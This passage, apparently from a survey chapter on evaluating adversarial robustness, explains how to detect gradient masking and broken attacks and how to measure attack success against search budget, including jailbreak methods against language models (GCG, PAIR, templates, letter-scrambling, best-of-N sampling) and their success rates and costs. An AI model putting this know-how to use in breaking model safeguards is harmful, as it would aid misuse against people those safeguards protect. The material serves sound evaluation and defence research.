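- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- An attack with no perturbation bound succeeds on fewer than 100% of inputs.
- Raising the perturbation bound does not raise the success rate.

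PGD can change direction at each step, while FGSM takes only one step, so if FGSM does better, PGD has probably got stuck at a local peak of the loss. Plotting the loss after each step for a few images will often show this. If the curve jumps up and down, a smaller step size may help.

A white-box attacker has access to everything a black-box attacker has, so if a black-box attack does better than the gradient attack, the gradient attack needs fixing. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the two attacks image by image, because an average can hide the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded. Those images may have something in common that explains why the gradient attack failed.

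Random sampling is a poor way to find rare adversarial examples. If adversarial examples fill a share p of the permitted region, n random samples hit at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100,000 samples, the probability is 0.01% if p is one in a billion and 63% if p is one in 100,000. A hit therefore suggests that adversarial examples are fairly common around the image, so a working gradient attack should have found one. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images.

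An attack with no perturbation bound should always succeed, so any failure means the attack is broken. SABRE's published results violated a version of this rule. A large finite bound also works for this test. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.2 is enough to make most images unrecognisable, so accuracy should fall to about the level of guessing.

A larger bound allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, plus others. If the attack's success rate doesn't rise with the bound, the search is failing to use the added perturbations. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the model's accuracy against the bound and extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero.

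Their 2019 checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, includes all five tests and adds others that help find the cause. If a defence is random, the tester can fix the random draw and attack again. If the attack still fails, it probably has some other fault. If a defence adds components to an ordinary network, the tester can remove them and attack what is left, which should be easy to fool. Anyone who invents a new attack should first try it on models already known to be vulnerable.

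### The signs on real models

Gomes ran several of these tests on CIFAR-10 models, including some trained in ways likely to mask gradients. The black-box attack was SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the model's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. AutoAttack was the strongest attack in the comparison. The table gives the models' accuracy under each attack, in per cent.

| Attack | Trained on PGD images, ε = 8/255 | Trained on FGSM images, ε = 16/255 | Gradient clipping | Adversarial interpolation | Feature Scatter |
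|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 71.0 | 93.0 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 35.0 | 77.0 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 17.0 | 88.5 | 39.0 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 73.5 | 67.5 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 61.5 |
| PGD, no bound | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| SPSA, 8/255 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

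The network trained on FGSM images shows the clearest sign of a broken search. FGSM raised its accuracy from 71% to 77%, and a larger bound raised it further, while PGD reduced it to zero. PGD also showed signs of failure against adversarial interpolation, whose imbalanced gradients had misdirected it. Doubling the bound lowered the defense's accuracy under PGD by only 3.5 points, and PGD without a bound still left it with 4% accuracy.

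PGD's failure on Feature Scatter is harder to detect. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 39%, so PGD had badly overestimated its robustness, but PGD with no bound on the perturbation reduced accuracy to zero, as it should. The network trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each parameter update, shows none of the five signs in these figures, although its accuracy was 11.5% under PGD and zero under AutoAttack.

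Comparing PGD with SPSA, a black-box attack, did little to reveal gradient masking. SPSA beat PGD by half a point on each of the two published defences, adversarial interpolation and Feature Scatter, but by two points on a network that Gomes did not consider masked, which was trained on PGD images at ε = 16/255.

Gomes proposes another sign, a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks, because it means the gradient at the original image points in a poor direction. This test identifies every masked model in the table, but it would also flag Gomes's ordinary ResNet-18, which kept 43% accuracy under FGSM and none under PGD. It also requires a strong attack for comparison, which a tester with masked gradients may not have.

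### Indicators of Attack Failure

The five signs come from comparing the final results of attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, instead defines six indicators of problems in the search itself. A program can compute each indicator for a single input, and each has a matching fix.

| Indicator | When it fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Use BPDA |
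| Unstable predictions | V(x) is at least 10% | Average over random draws or nearby points, as in EOT |
| Silent success | The last point of the search fails but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | D(x) is at least 1% | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the surrogate but not the target | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a bound | Change the loss |

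Two of them need a formula. V(x) measures how much the loss varies very close to the input:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

L₀ is the loss at the input, and L₁ to L_s are the losses at s = 100 random points within 0.001 of the input. If the loss is 2.0 at the input and the losses at the nearby points differ from it by 0.5 on average, V is 25% and the indicator fires.

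D(x) measures whether the search was still making progress when it stopped. These attacks minimise their loss, so a lower value is better:

$$D(x) = \frac{\left|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-k)}\right|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)}-\min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

Here L̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the lowest loss found up to step i, n is the number of steps and k = 10. If the best loss fell from 3.0 to 1.0 over the whole search, and from 1.1 to 1.0 in the last ten steps, D is 0.1/2.0, or 5%, so the attack needed more steps.

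The order of the tests matters because some failures make the later checks meaningless. The tester first checks ten random inputs for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, and repairs the attack if either problem appears on even one input. The tester then runs the attack on all the inputs, checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, fixes any problems and repeats the attack on the affected inputs. If the attack still fails and no check has found a problem, the tester removes the perturbation bound and runs the attack on ten inputs again.

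Pintor and colleagues deliberately set the thresholds low because they considered a missed failure worse than a false alarm. V averaged 0.02 for an ordinary network and 0.0006 for an adversarially trained one, but 0.41 and 1.0 for the two defences with noisy losses, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have separated the two groups. Defensive distillation scored zero on both V and D because a completely flat loss looks stable and fully optimised. The separate check for zero gradients is meant to catch this case.

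### The last point and the best point

The silent-success indicator detects the library fault mentioned earlier. Suppose PGD finds an adversarial example at step 30, but the loss is noisy and the image is classified correctly again by step 50. The PGD code in four widely used libraries, CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and Torchattacks, would have returned the image from step 50, and the tester would have recorded a failure. Against a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, the original attack found but discarded an adversarial example for 33% of images.

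AutoAttack had a related flaw. If it found no adversarial example, it returned the original image, so a tester had nothing useful to try on another model. A small wrapper around the attack fixes both problems by recording every point the attack tries and returning the best one.

### Accuracy before and after repair

Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. Most were already known to have faulty evaluations.

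| Defence | Indicators that fired on the original attack | Original robust accuracy | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
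| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| JPEG compression with an added output layer | Unavailable gradients, then transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Noise-based detector | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

No indicator fired on an ordinary network, where PGD left 0%, or on an adversarially trained one, where it left 48%.

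k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can switch values on or off, so the loss jumps. The repaired attack averaged the loss over 2,000 random points around the image, took more steps and kept the best result. Two indicators still fired afterwards, so even 9% may be too high.

The last two defences in the table reject inputs they classify as attacks. The noise-based detector comes from a system by Yu, Hu and colleagues that also counts gradient steps. The original attack had left out PGD's sign function, and the raw gradients were so small that the image barely changed. Pintor and colleagues restored the sign and doubled the steps to 100, which was enough to beat the detector. But they tested only that component, so their result doesn't show how well the two tests work together.

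Deep Neural Rejection gives the classifier an extra class for suspicious inputs, and nobody had broken it before. Its original attack also lacked the sign function and sometimes got trapped in the rejection class. The repaired attack took more steps and used a loss that steered the search away from that class. A ready-made attack would not necessarily have done as well. Auto-PGD left 2% robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss but 20% with the DLR loss. The DLR loss divides by a difference between class scores, and that difference comes close to zero when the detector gives an unusual input nearly equal scores for every class, as it tends to do.

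### An alarm on well-regarded models

Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six defences from leading venues, most of them listed on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The unconstrained-failure indicator fired on all six. The attack without a bound failed on two to five of the ten images for five defences, and on all ten for the sixth, which was trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training. The researchers concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

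That conclusion may be too strong. Gomes tested three of the same defences, and PGD without a bound reduced their accuracy to zero. At the usual bound of ε = 8/255, the stronger AutoAttack left them with 54.5% to 57% accuracy, within four points of their accuracy under PGD, so PGD had missed little. For these three models, the warning probably reflects how Auto-PGD behaved without a bound more than a large error in the published accuracy. Gomes did not test the model on which every attempt failed, so the warning still applies to that model.

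Even without a bound, a search can change a pixel by no more than the number of steps times the step size. The original attack on the ensemble-diversity defence took ten steps of 0.003, for a maximum change of 0.03. The bound was 0.031, so removing it made almost no difference. For this test to be informative, the number of steps times the step size should be at least 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey.

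### Planting an adversarial example

An attack with no limit on perturbation size is guaranteed to have a solution, but usually one far from the original image. Zimmermann and colleagues alter the model so that each test image must have an adversarial example within the normal bound, then run the original attack to see whether it finds one.

The test keeps every layer of the network except the last. These layers, written f*, turn an image into a list of features, from which the last layer normally picks a label. For each test image x, the tester draws random points well inside the permitted region and others exactly on its edge, and trains a new last layer g to tell the two groups apart:

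$$g(f^*(\hat x)) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for sampled points with } d(x,\hat x) < \xi\varepsilon \\ 1 & \text{for sampled points with } d(x,\hat x) = \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

where d is the distance and ξ is a number below 1 that leaves a gap between the groups. The original image belongs to class 0. If g separates the samples perfectly, every sampled point on the edge is an adversarial example within the bound. If it can't, the tester skips that image.

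Since the earlier layers stay the same, whatever hindered the attack on the real model should also hinder it in this test. The new last layer could accidentally fix a saturated output, so Zimmermann and colleagues rescale the layer to produce logits in the same range as the original ones.

The share of images on which the attack succeeds is its test score, and the pass mark is 95%. The score means little if the task is too easy, so the tester also tries random sampling with about as many queries as the attack uses. If random sampling scores 90%, an attack's score of 97% is weak evidence that the attack works well. The tester can make the task harder by sampling more inner points or by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted examples. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest version and ease it until the attack scores almost perfectly. An attack that doesn't reach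 that score on any version fails the test.

For one defence, the researchers compared three attacks that had left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they made the test harder, the two weaker attacks scored lower, but the strongest still found a planted example every time.

Defences with a detector need two versions of the test, and an attack has to pass both. In the regular version, the detector accepts all the planted examples, and the attack has to find a point that changes the label without being flagged. But the detector may rarely flag anything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass. In the inverted version, the detector flags the planted examples, and the attack has to find one of them.

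Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11. The remaining two led to new breaks:

- **A training method by Sarkar and colleagues.** The original attack scored 4%. The code had left some of the network's internal averages free to change during the attack, so the model shifted while the search was running. Freezing them and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
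- **A detector by Yang and colleagues.** The original attack ignored the detector and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack imitated the features of an ordinary image, scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack code was correct, but the testers gave it the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so on images the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. This error didn't show up in the test because the altered model always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the task any harder.

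Four of the stronger attacks that had broken defences also failed the test. The adversarial examples they found are still valid, but a better attack may exist. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues applied the same principle to text by testing ARCA and GBDA on tasks that brute force had already solved.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

The defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which merges noisy predictions with the CrossMax operation, had better evidence than most. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was high but believable, at about 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Its designers had also run an unbounded attack from a blank image towards a class such as "cat", and the resulting image had cat-like features. Many robust models produce similar results, so this suggested that an attack could follow the defence's gradients.

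To plot the spiky loss, Zhang and colleagues chose a direction d₁ from an image x towards an adversarial example and a random direction d₂ perpendicular to it, then measured the loss at x + αd₁ + βd₂ over a grid of α and β values. Fixing the random draw removed most of the spikes but left one substantial dip. Averaging over many draws gave a stable overall shape with small spikes. Randomness was clearly part of the problem, but the remaining dip was a sign of another cause. The later attacks confirmed that CrossMax also masked the gradients.

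In the planted-example test, the original evaluation code found the planted example only 60% of the time, far below the 95% pass mark.

The stronger attack described earlier cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.8% to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, where the model scored 64.1% without an attack, it cut accuracy from 47.9% to 13.8%. A second attack, based on Auto-PGD, allowed perturbations of three times the bound at first, then twice the bound, and then only the bound itself for the last 40% of its steps. The larger early limits help the search find a promising direction. Taking the better of the two attacks reduced accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

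A defence can produce recognisable cats and still have badly masked gradients, because a search can succeed over long distances, where only the broad shape of the loss matters, but get stuck within 8/255 of the image. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also had interpretable gradients but turned out to have little robustness.

Their own first version had the opposite problem, a bug that made the attack look stronger than it was. It ran the attack in stages and measured the bound from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so after k stages a pixel could have moved by k times the limit. Some perturbations were ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. The five warning signs would not have revealed it, because they only apply to attacks that succeed too rarely. The corrected code saves the finished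 images and scores them with a separate script.

### Defences that pass the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs of gradient masking might not cover every case, and Carlini and colleagues called the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". Many later papers still treated the absence of the five signs as proof that a defense did not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

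Popovic and colleagues tested Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights and learns during training how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the signs of gradient masking. The team trained a network with this noise adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes and compared it with the same network without noise. At ε = 4/255, accuracy under ten steps of PGD was 50.94% for the plain network and 60.60% for the noisy one. When PGD averaged its gradients over 25 random draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%. The noise had therefore made the network less robust, by more than six points. Other versions of the noise gave similar results, as did a transformer.

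The noisy network kept 71.24% accuracy under FGSM, so the iterative attack still did better than the one-step attack, as it should. The warning signs mostly rely on comparing attacks, and noise that weakens all of them can leave their order unchanged. The masking was also only partial, because the network had real robustness from adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but acknowledge that some masking may escape that too.

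Measuring robustness without running an attack doesn't solve the problem if the measurement also relies on gradients. CLEVER, a score proposed in 2018, is meant to estimate how far an attacker must move an image to fool the model. It samples gradients at random points around the image and uses them to estimate how fast the model's output can change there. If the true class leads by 10 points and the lead can shrink by at most 100 points per unit of distance, the attacker has to move the image by at least 0.1.

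Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, put a staircase function in front of an undefended network:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With c = 255, this only rounds each pixel to a level that an ordinary image file can hold, so the network works as before and is just as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat between its jumps. Every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER treats the network as one whose output never changes.

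CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which the theory allows. He made the ramps so narrow that a random sample would almost never land on one. In ordinary networks, rounding in saturated units can cause the same error, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Papers in 2026 still cite a few passed tests as evidence that a defense doesn't mask gradients. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a module that rescales a network's internal values. They argue that it doesn't obfuscate gradients because more attack steps and larger perturbation bounds both lower accuracy, and because a black-box attack does worse than white-box ones. But in their own results, a ResNet-18 kept 57.01% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with the module switched on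 at test time and 48.87% with it off. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the figures were 47.28% and 46.72%. The much smaller gain under AutoAttack suggests that the rescaling mainly makes PGD less effective. Training with the module did raise accuracy by three points over the original network.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tests classifiers that compare each input with stored examples. It reports that SPSA was weaker than PGD on most of them, "confirming there is no gradient masking". But it gave SPSA only 16 or 32 samples per gradient estimate, where Gomes had used 256. With such noisy estimates, SPSA may well lose to PGD even if the gradients are masked. The test did flag one type of model, and that result is more informative because even a weak SPSA was enough to reveal the problem.

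*Fluently Lying* (2026) attacks a system that locates objects in photographs. Part of its evidence against gradient masking is that white-box attacks had a strong effect while attacks prepared on other models had none. But attacks from other models can also fail because those models are too different from the target. The paper leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack for future work.

The available tests also work better on some systems than others. The planted-example test works best on a classifier whose last layer the tester can retrain, and most of the six indicators assume a search that follows gradients. *Auto-ART* found no single procedure for detecting gradient masking that covers all of deterministic models, randomized ones, models that take several kinds of input, and AI agents.

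## Raising the search budget

An attack with no faults can still fail because it stopped too early. To check for this, the tester raises the attack's budget and sees whether it succeeds more often. PGD can take more steps, restart from more random points, or average its gradient over more draws of a random defence. An attack that rewrites prompts can send more queries, and one that simply tries again can draw more samples. These measures of budget don't convert neatly into each other. For example, one step of PGD needs a single gradient, while one step of GCG needs hundreds of runs of the model. But all attacks use computation, and computation costs money, so either can serve as a common scale.

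### Reading a curve of success against budget

One long run is usually enough to draw the whole curve. If the program records the step at which the attack first succeeded on each input, the tester can read off the success rate at every smaller budget. (Auto-PGD is an exception because it plans its step sizes around the total number of steps, so the first 50 steps of a long run differ from a run of 50.)

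If the curve is still rising at its right-hand end, a longer search would have found more adversarial examples, so the reported robustness depends on where the tester stopped. The incomplete-optimisation indicator tests for the same problem on a single input by measuring whether the loss was still improving when the search stopped.

A flat curve is harder to interpret because the model may be robust or the search may have no signal to follow. When the gradient is zero, PGD returns the same image after ten steps or ten thousand. Similarly, a chatbot that uses greedy decoding normally gives the same reply to the same prompt, so a hundred samples provide no more information than one. It therefore helps to raise each quantity separately. If extra restarts produce new successes but extra steps don't, the search was getting stuck. If nothing helps, the tester can run the same attack with the same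 settings on a model known to be vulnerable. A rising curve on that model would make the flat curve better evidence of robustness.

### Repeated sampling

Without greedy decoding, a prompt that fails once may work the next time. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the formula for random sampling of perturbations applies here too, and the probability of at least one success in N tries is

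$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The formula also limits what a tester can conclude from failure. A hundred straight failures don't rule out a p of 3%, because they would happen about 5% of the time at that value. If p is 3%, the next hundred tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

The average p isn't enough to predict what happens at large N. Suppose two systems both fail on 2.5% of single tries. In the first, the attacker has a 2.5% chance of success per try on every task. In the second, half the tasks are immune and the attacker has a 5% chance per try on the rest.

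| Tries per task | Every task at 2.5% | Half immune, half at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% | 20% |
| 100 | 92% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

After ten tries per task, the two systems look almost the same. After a hundred, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all of one system's tasks and half of the other's. For a given average chance of success per try, differences between tasks always lower the success rate when the number of tries, N, is large, so putting the average into the formula overestimates that rate. The tester needs to know how the chance of success varies from task to task.

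### Predicting success at large N

Measuring this directly with 1,000 tries on each of 159 requests requires generating and judging 159,000 responses. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to predict the result from about 100 tries per request.

They assume that the chance of success on a single try, θ, varies between requests according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). A request survives N tries with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large N,

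$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)\;\approx\;1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share of unbroken requests therefore shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A tester who has already measured the success rate at n tries can drop the constant:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(N)\;\approx\;\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

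If 25% of requests are still unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.37, about 11% should be unbroken after 1,000. With an α of 0.16, the figure is 17%. A small α means that many requests have chances close to zero, so extra tries pay off slowly. (One comment in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas agree with the example.)

Those two values of α come from real attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with α = 0.16 appends strings from a trained generator, and the one with α = 0.37 randomly scrambles letters and capitals. The generator did better on single tries, but the scrambling attack had overtaken it by 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, the scrambling attack succeeded on 93% of requests and the generator on 75%. A comparison at one try would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order for an attacker willing to make many tries.

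To test the method, Feng and colleagues drew 10,000 responses for each of 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. They then predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries from a random 100 responses. The average error over the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the repeated-sampling formula, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. But a request with a 0.5% chance of success on each try has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries and a less than 1% chance of none in 1,000.

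The method assumes a Beta distribution, which passed a test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, the results were borderline or too many requests had chances near 0 or 1. The method still worked fairly well in those three, though one had the largest error of all, a prediction of 82.5% against a true figure of 88.6%. Overall, the method underestimated success more often than it overestimated it.

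It can err badly in the other direction if some requests are immune. Under a Beta distribution, every request breaks eventually. Fitting one to 100 tries per task on the half-immune system above gives an α of about 0.4, and the formula then predicts roughly 80% success at 1,000 tries, where the truth is 50%. Feng and colleagues offer an extension that adds a share π of immune requests:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)\;\approx\;(1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}\right)$$

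But π is hard to estimate from a small sample. A hundred tries will usually produce no successes whether a request is immune or has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding on each try, and that difference matters at very large N.

The method also assumes that tries are independent, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from each refusal. Its prediction applies only to one set of requests and one judge. For the scrambling attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate at 1,000 tries was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

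### Two results that depended on the budget

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that score texts, including retrievers, which rank passages by relevance to a search query. Their attack makes small edits to an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, and a program can check the ranking without a judge. The attack uses beam search. At each step, it makes several variants of each of the best versions so far, scores them all and keeps the best. They ran it on an ordinary retriever and on one trained to resist this kind of edit.

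| Search | Most variants scored | Success, ordinary retriever | Success, trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 versions, 8 variants each, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 16 versions, 16 variants each, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.66% | 78.01% |

Adversarial training seems to prevent almost nine in ten of the attack's successes with the small search, but it prevents only about two in ten with the large one. In the large search, training raised the average number of steps from 63 to 263, counting each failure as 512. The small search ended too early to find the successes that training had only delayed.

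The other case is a language-model attack that draws strings at random from a trained generator and appends them to a request. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) tested it in *SALSA* on Llama 2 13B with 100 harmful requests, counting a request as broken if a judge flagged any response. The last column shows what the repeated-sampling formula would give if every request had the same 5% chance.

| Samples per request | Measured success | Formula with p = 5% |
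|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

A tester who drew one sample per request would have reported that the model resisted 95% of attacks. The measured success rate stays close to the formula up to 35 samples and then falls below it, which is expected if some requests are harder to break than others. The comparison is rough, though, because the 5% single-sample success rate is based on only five successes. The extra samples take the attacker very little time, since generating all 100 strings took about 0.04 seconds per request.

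### Risk-compute curves

Counting tries is a poor way to compare attacks when one try can cost far more than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore plot success against computation. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and report them in TFLOPs, or trillions. Running a model once takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations. For each limit λ on the number of steps, they calculate two quantities:

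$$\hat R(\lambda)=\frac{\text{trials that succeed within }\lambda\text{ steps}}{\text{all trials}},\qquad \bar C(\lambda)=\text{average FLOPs used per trial}$$

A trial stops using computation once it succeeds. The risk-compute curve plots R̂ against C̄ as λ grows. Its main summary figure is the computation at which the success rate first reaches a threshold τ, here 50%:

$$C_{@\tau}=\min_\lambda\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge\tau\}$$

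The researchers record C@τ as infinite if the success rate never reaches τ within the budget. They also report an average efficiency, AE, defined as the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation. By that definition AE is a unitless number between 0 and 1, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP, so they must have been divided again. This makes C@0.5 easier to interpret.

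They ran three attacks on 200 HarmBench requests: GCG, PAIR (in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure), and a cheap attack that puts the request into a randomly chosen template. Some of the results:

| Model | C@0.5, GCG | C@0.5, templates | Success in ten steps, GCG | Success in ten steps, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |
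| Tulu 3 8B, first stage of safety training | ∞ | 52.4 | 31% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 25.7 | 54% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | ∞ | 21.2 | 36% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 24.5 | 67% | 83% |

The final version of Tulu 3 was easier to attack than a version from an earlier stage of its training. Extra safety training made Qwen3 more vulnerable to GCG, though it cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75%. The researchers suggest this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings. In the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, C@0.5 for the template attack varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

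GCG used 20 TFLOPs on the smaller Qwen2.5 model and 400 on the larger one. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so running it once takes about 14 times the computation, and most of the increase would appear even if the attack took the same number of steps on both. The fall in success from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists GCG more.

The infinite values need even more caution, because no attack ran for more than ten steps, compared with GCG's usual 500. An entry of ∞ means that ten steps weren't enough. With 128 candidates per step, the version that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran could examine at most 1,280 strings instead of the usual 256,000. It also started from 20 exclamation marks and replaced one token per step, so at least half of them remained at the end. In one experiment, strings prepared on a small surrogate succeeded on only 15% of requests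 to a larger model, and the paper concludes that success stays below 50% "regardless of the attack budget". The experiment can't support a claim about every budget, although the curve did flatten within the range tested.

### Prices in dollars

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, measures the search budget in money. In July 2026 it launched a public ranking of the safeguards on leading AI models, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers split known jailbreaks into component techniques and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. They then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. The score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with the toolkit. The figures below come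 from the announcement and the August technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a lower limit for this search method, and FAR.AI does not present it as proof of safety. The headline prices assume an attacker who puts in little effort and doesn't learn from partial successes. For some models, involving an expert produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The toolkit also covers only some known techniques. The low prices are stronger evidence than the high ones because they are based on jailbreaks that FAR.AI found.

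The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures an attacker's effort by the time a jailbreak takes. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models, but that the institute's testers had eventually broken every system they tried. These models were earlier than FAR.AI's, so the two sets of results don't conflict, but the institute's results show why a model that survives an automated toolkit may still be jailbroken by a skilled person given a day to try.

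### How much effort to assume

Researchers disagree about how large a budget an evaluation should allow. Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences, want defences tested against attackers who adapt and spend considerable resources. Ehghaghi and colleagues want evaluations to assume realistic costs. They argue that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than the result is worth, and that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers. They take the idea from classical computer security, which rates a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it.

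The case for testing with realistic limits on attacker effort is strongest when testers can jailbreak every model given enough time. A test with unlimited effort then gives every model the same score, even if one takes 10 minutes to jailbreak and another takes 7 hours. That difference in time may decide whether a casual attacker gives up, or whether the provider notices the attempts and closes the account.

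But a cost estimate, like a robust accuracy, is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. On a middle version of Tulu 3, GCG needed 521 TFLOPs to reach 50% success and the template attack needed 41, so a tester who ran only GCG would have overstated the compute needed to break that model by a factor of almost 13. Any measured cost is an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, and it falls whenever someone finds a better attack or computation gets cheaper. And after someone has spent $14,000 on a universal jailbreak, others can copy it for nothing.

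The costs must also be large enough to deter an attacker. The GCG runs in *Risk Under Pressure* took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. At a rental price of $1 an hour, that is at most five cents per request. Differences this small can rank models, but they would not deter a real attacker.

The right budget therefore depends on the claim. A designer who claims that a defence stops an attack altogether should test it with the largest budget available, because a success at any budget refutes the claim. A designer who claims that breaking the defence costs at least $10,000 needs to test the best available attacks up to that amount, including attacks by skilled people, whose time counts towards the cost. In either case, publishing the whole curve lets readers apply their own limit.

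### False successes at large N

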